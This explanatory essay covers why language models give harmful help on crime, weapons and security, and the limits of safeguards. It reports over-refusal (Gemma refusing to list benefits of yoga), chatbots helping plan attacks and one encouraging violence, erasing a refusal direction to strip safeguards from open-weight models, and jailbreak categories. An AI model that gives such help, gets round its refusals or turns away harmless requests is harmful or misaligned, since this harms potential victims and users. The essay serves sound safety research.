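# How language models come to produce harmful content on crime, weapons and security, and why it is hard to prevent

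## What counts as harmful help, and how a language model comes to give it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that people use by conversing with them. People ask them about nearly everything, including crime, weapons and security. Most people who ask about these subjects are students, writers, guards, tradespeople or people who are just curious. A few intend harm, and the answers sometimes help them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers, and close accounts. Even so, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concludes in its briefing *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025)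 that no current system is immune to misuse.

### Topic and harm

A locksmith, a novelist and a burglar might each ask a language model why common door locks fail. The locksmith wants to explain to a customer why a better lock is worth the money, the novelist is writing a chapter, and the burglar wants to get through somebody's back door. They all type the same words and get the same reply, that the parts inside a cheap lock fit loosely and wear, and that a lock in that state may open without its key. Only the burglar could use this reply to do harm, and if he has been opening locks for ten years, he learns nothing from it.

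A sensitive topic, such as locks, is one on which some answers could help someone do harm but many could not. Harmful assistance is a narrower category, covering only output that makes it easier for a particular person to cause harm. Whether a text does that depends on who reads it, what they intend to do, and what they could have done without it. Some researchers have run trials to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have had.

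As questions become more specific, the mix of people asking them changes. Few novelists need to know how long the lock on a particular street door would hold, though a locksmith might. At the extreme, hardly anyone has an innocent need for a full working procedure for a chemical weapon, so a developer can treat the content itself as forbidden. For GPT-4, its leading model in March 2023, OpenAI concentrated on content that could do damage in any context. The company acknowledged in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its assessment of harm left out the context of use, which does much to determine whether a text ends up harmful.

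That leaves a great deal of dual-use material, meaning knowledge or code that can serve both lawful and harmful ends. OpenAI published an example in which its staff gave the public version of GPT-4 some program code and asked it to find the weaknesses. The reply listed five, with repairs for most of them. The code's owner could use that list to fix the program, but an intruder could also use it to find a way in.

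No one has drawn a clear line between harmful and harmless help. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a report that the German Federal Office for Information Security first issued in May 2023 and revised in January 2025, gives two reasons. Standards for what a model may output differ with the cultural or scientific setting, so a passage that belongs in a toxicology course may be out of place in a homework helper. Possible requests and answers also vary so much that an exhaustive filter is hard to build. *Hacking with AI*, an early 2024 report from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, goes through a cyberattack phase by phase and reaches a similar view, finding that the script or email a hacker wants closely resembles one an honest user wants. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University,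 doubts that any company can build a chatbot that always tells a terrorist from a student writing a term paper on how viruses spread in a subway car.

GAO likewise holds that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. There are two reasons for this, and they call for different remedies. Sometimes the text doesn't reveal the sender's intention. The locksmith and the burglar send identical requests, so neither a person nor a better model could tell them apart from the text alone. At other times the wording disguises a purpose that an attentive person would spot, and better models can improve at detecting it.

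### How the text arises

Developers build a language model in stages, beginning with pre-training on an enormous body of text. At each point in a passage the program assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, it reduces the quantity

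L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which grows whenever the model gave a low probability to what in fact followed. Take a sentence from the history of chemistry: "The Italian chemist who first made nitroglycerin was Ascanio …". To put a high probability on "Sobrero", the parameters have to carry the fact in some form. The same pressure acts on every other passage in the corpus, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook, a crime report, a manual for security guards or a quarrel about locks on a hobby forum. Nothing in the formula marks a passage as dangerous. Nor do developers generally verify the origin and quality of everything they feed in, Alt and colleagues note, because there is too much of it.

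A model fresh from pre-training only continues text. Given a question, it may produce four more, as if continuing an exam paper. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour and found that they had trouble getting the pre-trained model to show any. The model had the knowledge, but in a form that was awkward to use.

The next stage of training teaches the model to follow instructions. People write sample answers or choose the best of several, and further training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. Training on people's comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's experts worked with GPT-4-early, a version of GPT-4 with this training but few safeguards, and it answered their questions. When asked about making a bomb, it gave a general overview of steps and considerations, part of which OpenAI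 redacted in the published version. Training a model to answer a locksmith's questions therefore also makes the same knowledge available to everyone else.

A final stage of training teaches the model when to refuse, meaning to decline what the user asked. A model that always refused would be safe but useless, so the training has to reward answers as well. OpenAI collected requests for harmful content and requests that were certainly safe, and used GPT-4 itself as a classifier, a separate program that labels a request or an answer. Following a written rubric, the classifier labeled each reply as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (such as evasive or rambling), forbidden content, or a safe answer. Training rewarded the model for refusing the harmful requests and for not refusing the harmless ones.

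The balance is easy to get wrong. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. This is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A later version expressed disapproval of smoking and then answered the question. In OpenAI's own tests, the finished model was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. Developers have since added safe completions, which replace a flat refusal with as much help as the model can give without the dangerous detail.

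Refusal training does not remove what a model learned in pre-training. It rewards a different reply to certain requests but does not reward forgetting. OpenAI's exam results are consistent with this. On multiple-choice exams, the pre-trained GPT-4 and the version that had been through RLHF did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass exams comes mostly from pre-training. This evidence is indirect, because the exams covered subjects such as law, biology and wine, and a model could lose one narrow subject without moving the average. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to withhold, are stronger evidence, because they can only yield accurate instructions if the model still has the knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked on the launch version of GPT-4.

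Developers would hardly want to remove all of this knowledge, either. A model needs some representation of what an explosive is to refuse to design one, and warning labels rely on the same chemistry that someone could abuse.

### The kinds of help

Alt and colleagues separate misuse from attacks on AI because a person who misuses a model in this way does not have to break anything. The model does what it was built for, and the harm lies in the user's purpose. They list seven risks of misuse, including fake content, faked identities, knowledge gathering for crime, malware, and the re-identification of people in anonymised data. DFRLab instead sorts misuse by type of output, into text, code, analysis of either, media and instruction. Asking what the user receives is more useful for judging safeguards.

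| Kind of help | A harmless example | What a web search already offers |
|---|---|---|
| Stating facts | Which grades of door lock resist force longest | Nearly all of it, to someone who knows what to look for |
| Combining scattered facts into a plan | Turning a floor plan, a shift roster and a lock catalogue into a week of security checks | The pieces, without the combination |
| Troubleshooting | Working out from a tenant's description why a new lock jams | An answer, if somebody has posted the same fault |
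| Writing code | A script that finds outdated software on the user's own server | Ready-made programs, which the user must adapt |
| Writing deceptive text | A mock email from "the IT department" for training staff | Samples, none of them fitted to the recipient |
| Encouraging the user | Telling a nervous apprentice that he is ready for his exam | Nothing in itself, though the forums it leads to may |
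| Acting through tools | Ordering the locks and booking the fitter | Nothing: the user still has to act |

A chatbot can give harmful help using only public information if that information is hard to find or piece together. The common objection that chatbots only repeat what anyone can look up is stronger for plain facts. OpenAI's testers put questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both GPT-4 and search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy, and OpenAI concluded that the risk came from information that is public but hard to find. GPT-4 also gave some answers that were vague, impractical or wrong, and these problems were more common in longer answers. Building a weapon also takes materials and equipment, which are often hard to get.

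MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, GAO investigators got usable attack-planning information from four public chatbots in under 12 hours each, though they also used outside sources and their own experience. It is unknown whether a search engine would have served them as well. Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised this point, and GAO replied that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its remit, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

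Pieces of information that are harmless on their own can do harm when combined. Alt and colleagues give the example of a court that publishes a judgment with the names blacked out but leaves in the places, companies and file numbers. A model trained on news reports about the case might link these details to a person. A safeguard that looks for secret items would find nothing to stop, because no single item is secret.

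The gap between a chatbot and a search engine is wider for troubleshooting, because a search returns pages written for other people. Alt and colleagues point out that a chatbot's dialogue can give a criminal a basic understanding of a subject, pitched to what he already knows. Testers of GPT-4 singled out its feedback on a user's plan for acquiring materials as something a weapon-builder might value. To use such feedback well, however, a user must be able to tell when it is wrong. In June 2023 DFRLab had four people, three of whom had never written code, play online hacking games for a week with either ChatGPT or Google. The test was too small to settle much, but ChatGPT seemed to help the novices get to working code faster, though they were badly placed to notice when its answers were misleading.

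Code has the most direct effect of anything a model writes, because a computer can run it unchanged. Alt and colleagues thought that people with few technical skills could now generate malicious programs, but in January 2025 they saw no evidence that language models had noticeably increased the amount of malware. They offered several explanations: spreading malware successfully takes broad, current expertise that a model hardly replaces, antivirus programs would often recognise the generated parts, and it is difficult to prove afterwards that a model wrote a given program. The last explanation weakens their observation, because a lack of evidence means little if investigators cannot tell whether a model wrote the malware. By November 2026, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, had told Cybernews that he had no doubt people were using AI for attacks, though he gave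 no count (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

Unlike all of the above, deceptive text conveys no dangerous knowledge. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, may contain nothing but a polite request. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was poor at finding targets but effective at drafting such messages once a tester supplied background on the recipient. The model helps the attacker by lowering costs. GAO cites an academic estimate that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95 per cent.

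Encouragement conveys no knowledge either, so it is easy to overlook, and a filter that looks for instructions would let it through. GAO counts a chatbot's failure to discourage self-harm as harmful content, even when nobody set out to misuse the system. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as users planning shootings, assassinations and bombings, and scored discouragement separately from practical help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots discouraged violence in 12 per cent of cases on average. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that one of them, Character.AI, encouraged the user to commit violence.

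Finally, a model with access to tools, which developers call an agent, can carry out steps itself. One of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to tools including a literature search, a web search and a chemical supplier's catalogue. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds for sale, and OpenAI warned that the same method would work for dangerous substances. Walsh compares the change to going from a chatbot that plans a holiday to an agent that books it. An agent that takes some of the steps for a person leaves them fewer chances to fail or reconsider.

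### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful assistance. It can be part of the training data, the model's behaviour, the filters around the model or the handling of accounts. Alt and colleagues match nine of their twenty countermeasures to knowledge gathering for crime. Two of the nine are choosing a model carefully and testing it, and the other seven cover all four of these areas. The German office still expects some risk to remain, partly because removing it would limit what the models can do.

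The earliest step a developer can take is to filter out harmful material before training, as OpenAI did with some of the erotic text in GPT-4's training data. This is difficult with dual-use knowledge, because removing lock manuals, for example, makes the model less useful to locksmiths as well as burglars. The developer must also decide what to remove before seeing any user's request.

Ways to change a model's behaviour include the refusal training described above and training on manipulated requests. Another is "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it responds as though it had never been trained on certain texts.

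Filters are classifiers that read the request before the model does, or the answer before the user does. A provider can replace one without retraining the model. Filters also make systematic mistakes. For example, OpenAI mentions the risk that a classifier will pass a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but mark the same story unsafe when the characters are queer.

A provider can also act on a user's account by limiting the number of requests, keeping logs, and suspending users whose requests the filters repeatedly block. An account's history can show a pattern that a single message can't. Someone who asks about locks, then about one address, then about when the owners go on holiday stands out from most users, though a novelist plotting a burglary might ask the same things.

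Filters and accounts depend on the model running on the provider's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without either. The only remaining protections are the model's training data and trained behaviour, and anyone with the parameters can retrain the behaviour.

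## Whether models represent what a request means: the argument and the measurements

Refusal training can show a model only a sample of the requests that people will send. The model might judge a new request by what it asks for or by the words it shares with that sample. Usually both lead to the same reply, but they lead to different replies to a question such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", where a violent word names an ordinary trade in financial options. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, refused to answer this question and also declined to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

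### The argument from form

Some linguists expect such mistakes for theoretical reasons. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the letters and their order, and meaning is the relation between form and what someone intends to communicate with it. Pre-training supplies only form. A model can learn that "lock" tends to appear near "key" and "door", but on this argument nothing in the text connects these words to actual objects.

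Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a thought experiment, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) retell in *Meaning without reference in large language models* before disputing it. An octopus listens in on a conversation between two people on land until it can use their words correctly. It then has to pick out a coconut from several objects. Being able to use the word "coconut" and knowing which words usually accompany it don't help, because the octopus has never encountered a coconut or the things those other words stand for.

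Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied this to the language models of the day. They described a "stochastic parrot" as a system that strings together language from its training data according to how likely the pieces are to combine, with no reference to meaning. Readers supply the coherence, because people interpret fluent text as if someone meant something by it. As evidence, they cited tests of language understanding on which models had scored well by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. They also considered users who ask for "dangerous knowledge", such as how to avoid taxes. They thought the answers would not be credible but might hint at what was in the training data, which could help the user search elsewhere. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with search engines has since made that estimate out of date.

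If the argument from form is right, a model would refuse innocent requests that contain an alarming word and answer harmful ones whose wording did not resemble anything it had learned to refuse. More training examples would cover more wordings, but the model would still not recognize the purpose those wordings share.

Even if the sceptical argument is right, models can still help people cause harm. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the sceptical side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, but they accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. A burglar could therefore get useful help from a model's text even if it means nothing to the model.

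### Three replies and a rejoinder

Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning does not depend on contact with objects. Nobody can point to justice, and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms mean something. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because they understand its role in paying for a letter's delivery. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Text contains a good deal of information about those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They cite a finding that a model trained on text alone recovered much of the pattern of which colours are close to which.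 They grant that such a model lacks parts of a full concept, such as what a thing looks like.

On their view, researchers can't tell from a model's training data or design alone whether it has a concept. They have to look at how its internal states relate to each other. A model has part of the concept of burglary if its state for "burglary" is related in the right way to its states for "lock", "owner" and "permission".

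Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In their example, Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. (Gödel did.) When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, although he knows almost nothing about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Luke's sentence is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, not because of his beliefs, which fit Gödel better. In the same way, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm". The words in a model's training data have histories of this kind, so the words in its output may refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that they do, because that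 depends on whether a model counts as part of the community. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues, against Bender and Koller, that human text is not a set of random marks, because people produced it in their dealings with the world.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that inherited reference is not enough. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or sports equipment, and only the speaker's intention settles which. The same goes for "Malik is quite tall", which may be true if he is five and false if he is thirty. They argue that a language model has no intentions that could settle such cases, and that there is therefore no fact about what its sentence means. Piantadosi and Hill think that models do have intentions of a sort, because a model's words come from internal states that are already meaningfully related.

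Much of this dispute doesn't matter for designing a safeguard. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a word's history may fix what it refers to even if the model has no grasp of that history. So "bomb" in a model's output could refer to bombs while the model's refusals still depended on the wording. A developer needs to know whether something inside the model differs between a request to kill a person and a request to kill the lights, and whether the model's behaviour depends on that difference. Pavlick, whose argument *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, holds that researchers should also settle the wider question by studying representations, not by thought experiment alone. The language-processing researchers who responded to a 2022 survey were split, with about half agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

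### Finding a direction

A model turns each token of a request into a long list of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers then updates. Each token's list also depends on the tokens before it, so the list for a token near the end can carry information about the whole request. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and the same arithmetic applies.

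To look for harm in this space, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer and one token, average each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result, r, is a vector pointing from the harmless average to the harmful average. If the two sets differ only in harmfulness, r is a harmfulness direction.

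Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (1, 5), which average to (1, 4). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, −2). A new request, "how to kill the lights in my room", gives (2, 6). Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows from the origin line up. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The new request scores 0.71 against the harmful average and 1.00 against the harmless one. The difference is −0.29, which puts the request on the harmless side.

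Researchers can also add the direction to the request's activations, which they call steering. Here (2, 6) plus (3, −2) is (5, 4), which scores 0.98 against the harmful average and 0.80 against the harmless one. The difference is now +0.18, so the request has moved to the harmful side even though its wording hasn't changed. If steering changes a real model's behavior, the direction affects what the model does and isn't just correlated with harm.

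### Refusal and harm come apart

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that controlled refusal. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Refusal training had apparently made refusal in these models depend on one direction, which anyone with the parameters could add or erase.

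The experiment could not show whether the direction represented harm or only refusal. The models refused nearly every harmful request and answered nearly every harmless one, so the two averages differed in both harmfulness and refusal.

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by collecting the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They used three open-weight models, Llama 2 and Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters each and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They read the activations at the last token of the user's own words and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the fixed markers that a chat program adds after every message. At the end of the user's words, the activations grouped on average by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless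 one. At the end of the whole input, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction led to refusals of up to 94 per cent of these requests and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which harm and refusal called for opposite answers. They took requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room" and asked the model whether each could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for the lights is "No", which is also how a refusal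 begins. Steering towards harm changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". When the request was harmful, steering away from harm changed the answer to "No", but steering away from refusal did not.

This is the best evidence that these models represent harm separately from refusal. However, the two directions were not tested in quite the same way. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to reword the question for different models, since small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They describe their result as an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger models.

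Qwen2 also represented different categories of harm differently. When the researchers computed a separate harm direction for each category, the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others. The refusal directions were much more alike, at 0.89. When they tried to steer the model into judging hateful and violent requests harmless, the direction from the same category succeeded every time, and the direction from political campaigning succeeded in 32 per cent of cases. A safeguard that represents harm by one average direction will therefore work better for some subjects than for others.

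Later work has also complicated Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can each control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those where a model lacks the ability or the request is unclear, and finds a different direction for each. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect: fewer wrong answers but more over-refusal. The single direction is therefore a good description of how to control refusal but too simple an account of how models store it.

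### A detector built on the harmfulness direction

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it answers, a developer could detect that signal and act on it. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It computes the difference in cosine similarity described in the toy example at every layer, averages the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the score is positive. They call this score the model's "belief", though it measures only how close a request lies to two averages. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier from Meta, on requests that the chat model itself had got wrong, including successful jailbreaks of three broad types.

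| Test requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that add a string of characters | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks that use a set template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

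*Percentage labelled correctly, Latent Guard first and Llama Guard 3 second.*

Latent Guard matched or beat Llama Guard 3 in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It needs almost no extra computation, because the chat model computes the activations anyway. It caught some jailbreaks because they suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm score high. As the persuasion row shows, though, persuasive wording sometimes turned the harm score itself negative, and the detector could not catch those requests.

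Zhao and colleagues also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 examples. The models began answering these requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. That fits the earlier observation that refusal training changes a model's replies more than its knowledge. A detector based on the harm score would help a provider whose customers can retrain a hosted model, but it wouldn't help with open-weight models, because users can run those without the detector.

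Latent Guard did much worse on requests from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 caught 47 per cent of the unsafe messages and passed 93 per cent of the safe ones, while the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught 34 per cent and passed 80 per cent. On a test set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20 and 51 per cent of the harmful texts, depending on the category, while Llama Guard 3 caught between 50 and 94 per cent. Adding a few examples from the category, such as 50, raised the share the Qwen2 version caught to between 83 and 95 per cent. The Llama 2 version caught at least 80 per cent in every category of the OpenAI set without extra examples, but it passed only 35 per cent of the safe messages on ToxicChat, so it may just have been flagging most of its inputs.

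*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for failures like these. The paper re-examined detectors that read a model's activations and found that they had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions. Simple programs that look only at short sequences of words did about as well. This finding raises the stochastic parrot objection about the detectors rather than the model.

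Zhao and colleagues' detector may have relied partly on sentence form. The harmful requests they print are mostly commands to create or develop something, while the harmless ones that models wrongly refused are questions. Their pool of harmless examples included other questions from the same collection, so sentence form could have helped the detector score well on the wrongly refused questions. Trigger words alone could not have produced that result, because the collection consists of harmless questions containing words such as "kill" and "strangle". The steering experiment is harder to explain by sentence form alone, because a direction that encoded only sentence form should not change a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm.

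### Whether models can predict their own refusals

All of these measurements need access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outsiders. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked the models instead. Gondil wrote or collected 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud, at five levels of harm from plainly educational to plainly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the request itself in a new conversation with no record of the prediction.

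| Model | All requests | Usually answered, sometimes refused | Usually refused, sometimes answered | Predictions made with top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

*Percentage of predictions that were correct.*

Accuracy alone can mislead, because a model that refused nearly everything could score well by always predicting refusal. Gondil therefore also computed sensitivity, a measure from the psychology of perception:

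d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts each share into a distance on the bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, while a model with 95 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 3.3. The four models scored between 2.4 (GPT-5.2) and 3.5 (Claude Sonnet 4). Llama scored 3.3 but had the lowest accuracy, because it predicted refusal far too often.

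Most prediction errors came at the fourth level of harm, "likely harmful", where the models refused 57 per cent of requests. The middle level, which Gondil had labelled borderline, was easier to predict because the models answered almost everything. Gondil names weapons as the hardest topic, with accuracy between 85.6 and 91.9 per cent, and suggests that this is because legitimate questions about history and chemistry overlap with harmful ones. But GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech and fraud than on weapons, so the difficulty is not limited to dual-use subjects.

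Gondil concludes that safety training creates representations of harm that a model can partly access. But a model that refused requests because of certain words, and predicted its refusals from the same words, would also score well. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing the model's predictions with those of an outside predictor, such as a program that only counts words.

The paraphrases are better evidence of whether refusals follow meaning. GPT-5.2 refused some versions of a request and answered others in 75 of the 300 cases, and the two Claude models did so in 32 to 38, although the versions were supposed to ask for the same thing. Part of this may be chance, since a model can give different replies to identical text. Even so, in a quarter of cases GPT-5.2's decision did not depend only on what the request asked for. Each request had three versions, so the share refused would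 normally be none, a third, two thirds or all. The design could therefore hardly have found requests that a model refused about half the time, and their near absence does little to support Gondil's view that models are rarely in real doubt.

The figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. When he counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8 per cent, while Llama's stayed at 79.7 per cent.

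### How much of the argument survives

The steering experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have no representation of harm. When researchers changed a particular internal quantity in three models, the models' stated judgment of a request also changed. Changing the quantity that governs refusal did not have the same effect.

Bender and Koller could accept this and keep their argument, which concerns systems trained only on form. All three models had also been trained on which requests to answer and which to refuse, and that training conveys people's judgments about harm as well as their sentences. Testing the original claim would require looking for a harmfulness direction in a model that has only been pre-trained. The distinction matters little for safeguards, because the chatbots people use have all had the later training.

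Having a direction that separates two sets of requests is also much less than understanding them. Someone who understands why a request is dangerous can say what would make it safe, and can recognise the same danger in an unfamiliar form. Latent Guard's results on outside data suggest that small models, or at least the methods for reading them, are poor at recognising danger in unfamiliar forms. It is unknown whether larger models are better at this. Gondil's study included much larger models but measured only their behaviour.

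Better representations would still not reveal a purpose that is missing from the text. If a locksmith and a burglar ask a question in the same words, the model's activations are identical at every layer. No direction in activation space can separate the two requests, so any filter that sees only the text must make some errors.

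## Proofs about the limits of filtering

How many errors a text-only filter must make depends on who sends the text. Suppose that a share p of the people who send one identical request mean harm. The filter has to treat them all alike. If it refuses, it wrongs the share 1 − p who meant no harm, and if it answers, it helps the share p who did. Leaving the decision to chance doesn't improve matters. A rule that refuses with probability q errs on a share

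q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

of the senders. This is a weighted average of 1 − p and p, so it never falls below the smaller of the two.

Suppose 1,000 people ask, in the same words, how long the lock on a certain street door would hold, and 5 of them are burglars. Refusing everyone wrongly turns away 995 people, and answering everyone helps 5 burglars. No rule based only on the text can average fewer than 5 errors.

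Counting errors this way treats refusing a locksmith as equal to helping a burglar, which few developers would accept. If helping one burglar does as much damage as refusing H honest people, refusal is the better policy when 5H exceeds 995, or when H is above 199. H is probably lower than that for a door lock, but it is far higher for a nerve agent, so a developer may reasonably refuse a request about nerve agents even if almost everyone who sends it is innocent.

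The bound assumes that the filter must either answer or refuse, but a safe completion is a third option. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, which grades each answer separately for safety and helpfulness, so a partial answer can do well on both. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) also leaves room for useful but limited explanations. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on the same task with a harmless, an unclear and a malicious purpose, and calls for limited help when the purpose is unclear or malicious. It also found that models' answers to the unclear version often changed when the wording changed slightly. A partial answer makes both kinds of error less serious, but if the locksmith needs exactly the detail that the burglar needs, the filter must still choose whether to give it.

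The bound also assumes that the filter has access only to the text. Suppose that account histories divide the 1,000 people into a group of 100 with 4 burglars in it and a group of 900 with 1. Refusing only the smaller group would stop 4 burglars and wrongly refuse 96 people. Without the histories, a provider would have to refuse 800 people at random to stop 4 burglars on average.

### Deciding what a text means

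Most people who mean harm word their requests differently from everyone else, so a filter can try to recognise a forbidden meaning however it is worded. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether any filter could do this perfectly. They describe a filter as a function that passes every text in a permitted set and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A syntactic rule, such as a list of banned words, defines the set by the characters in the text, and a program can easily check it. A semantic rule defines the set by what the text means or does.

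Their first result concerns program code, whose meaning is what it does when it runs. It builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. A program that could always tell whether code is harmful would make this possible. For any harmless program A, one could write a second program that runs A and then deletes the user's files. The second program does damage only if A stops, so checking whether it is harmful would reveal whether A stops. Since no program can determine that in every case, no program can always tell whether code is harmful. Rice's theorem extends this reasoning to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs share or all lack. Mathematicians call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

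*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) generalizes the argument. If a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all the forbidden texts and passes all the others exists exactly when some program can decide which texts are forbidden, because either one could serve as the other. When no program can decide this, every filter gets infinitely many texts wrong, because a filter with finitely many errors could be made perfect by adding a list of exceptions.

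Both groups acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real chatbots. A chatbot's answers have a maximum length, so the number of possible answers is finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would make a perfect filter. But there is no general method for drawing up such a list. Glukhov and colleagues point to antivirus software, whose makers have found it hard to judge unfamiliar programs even though every real computer is finite.

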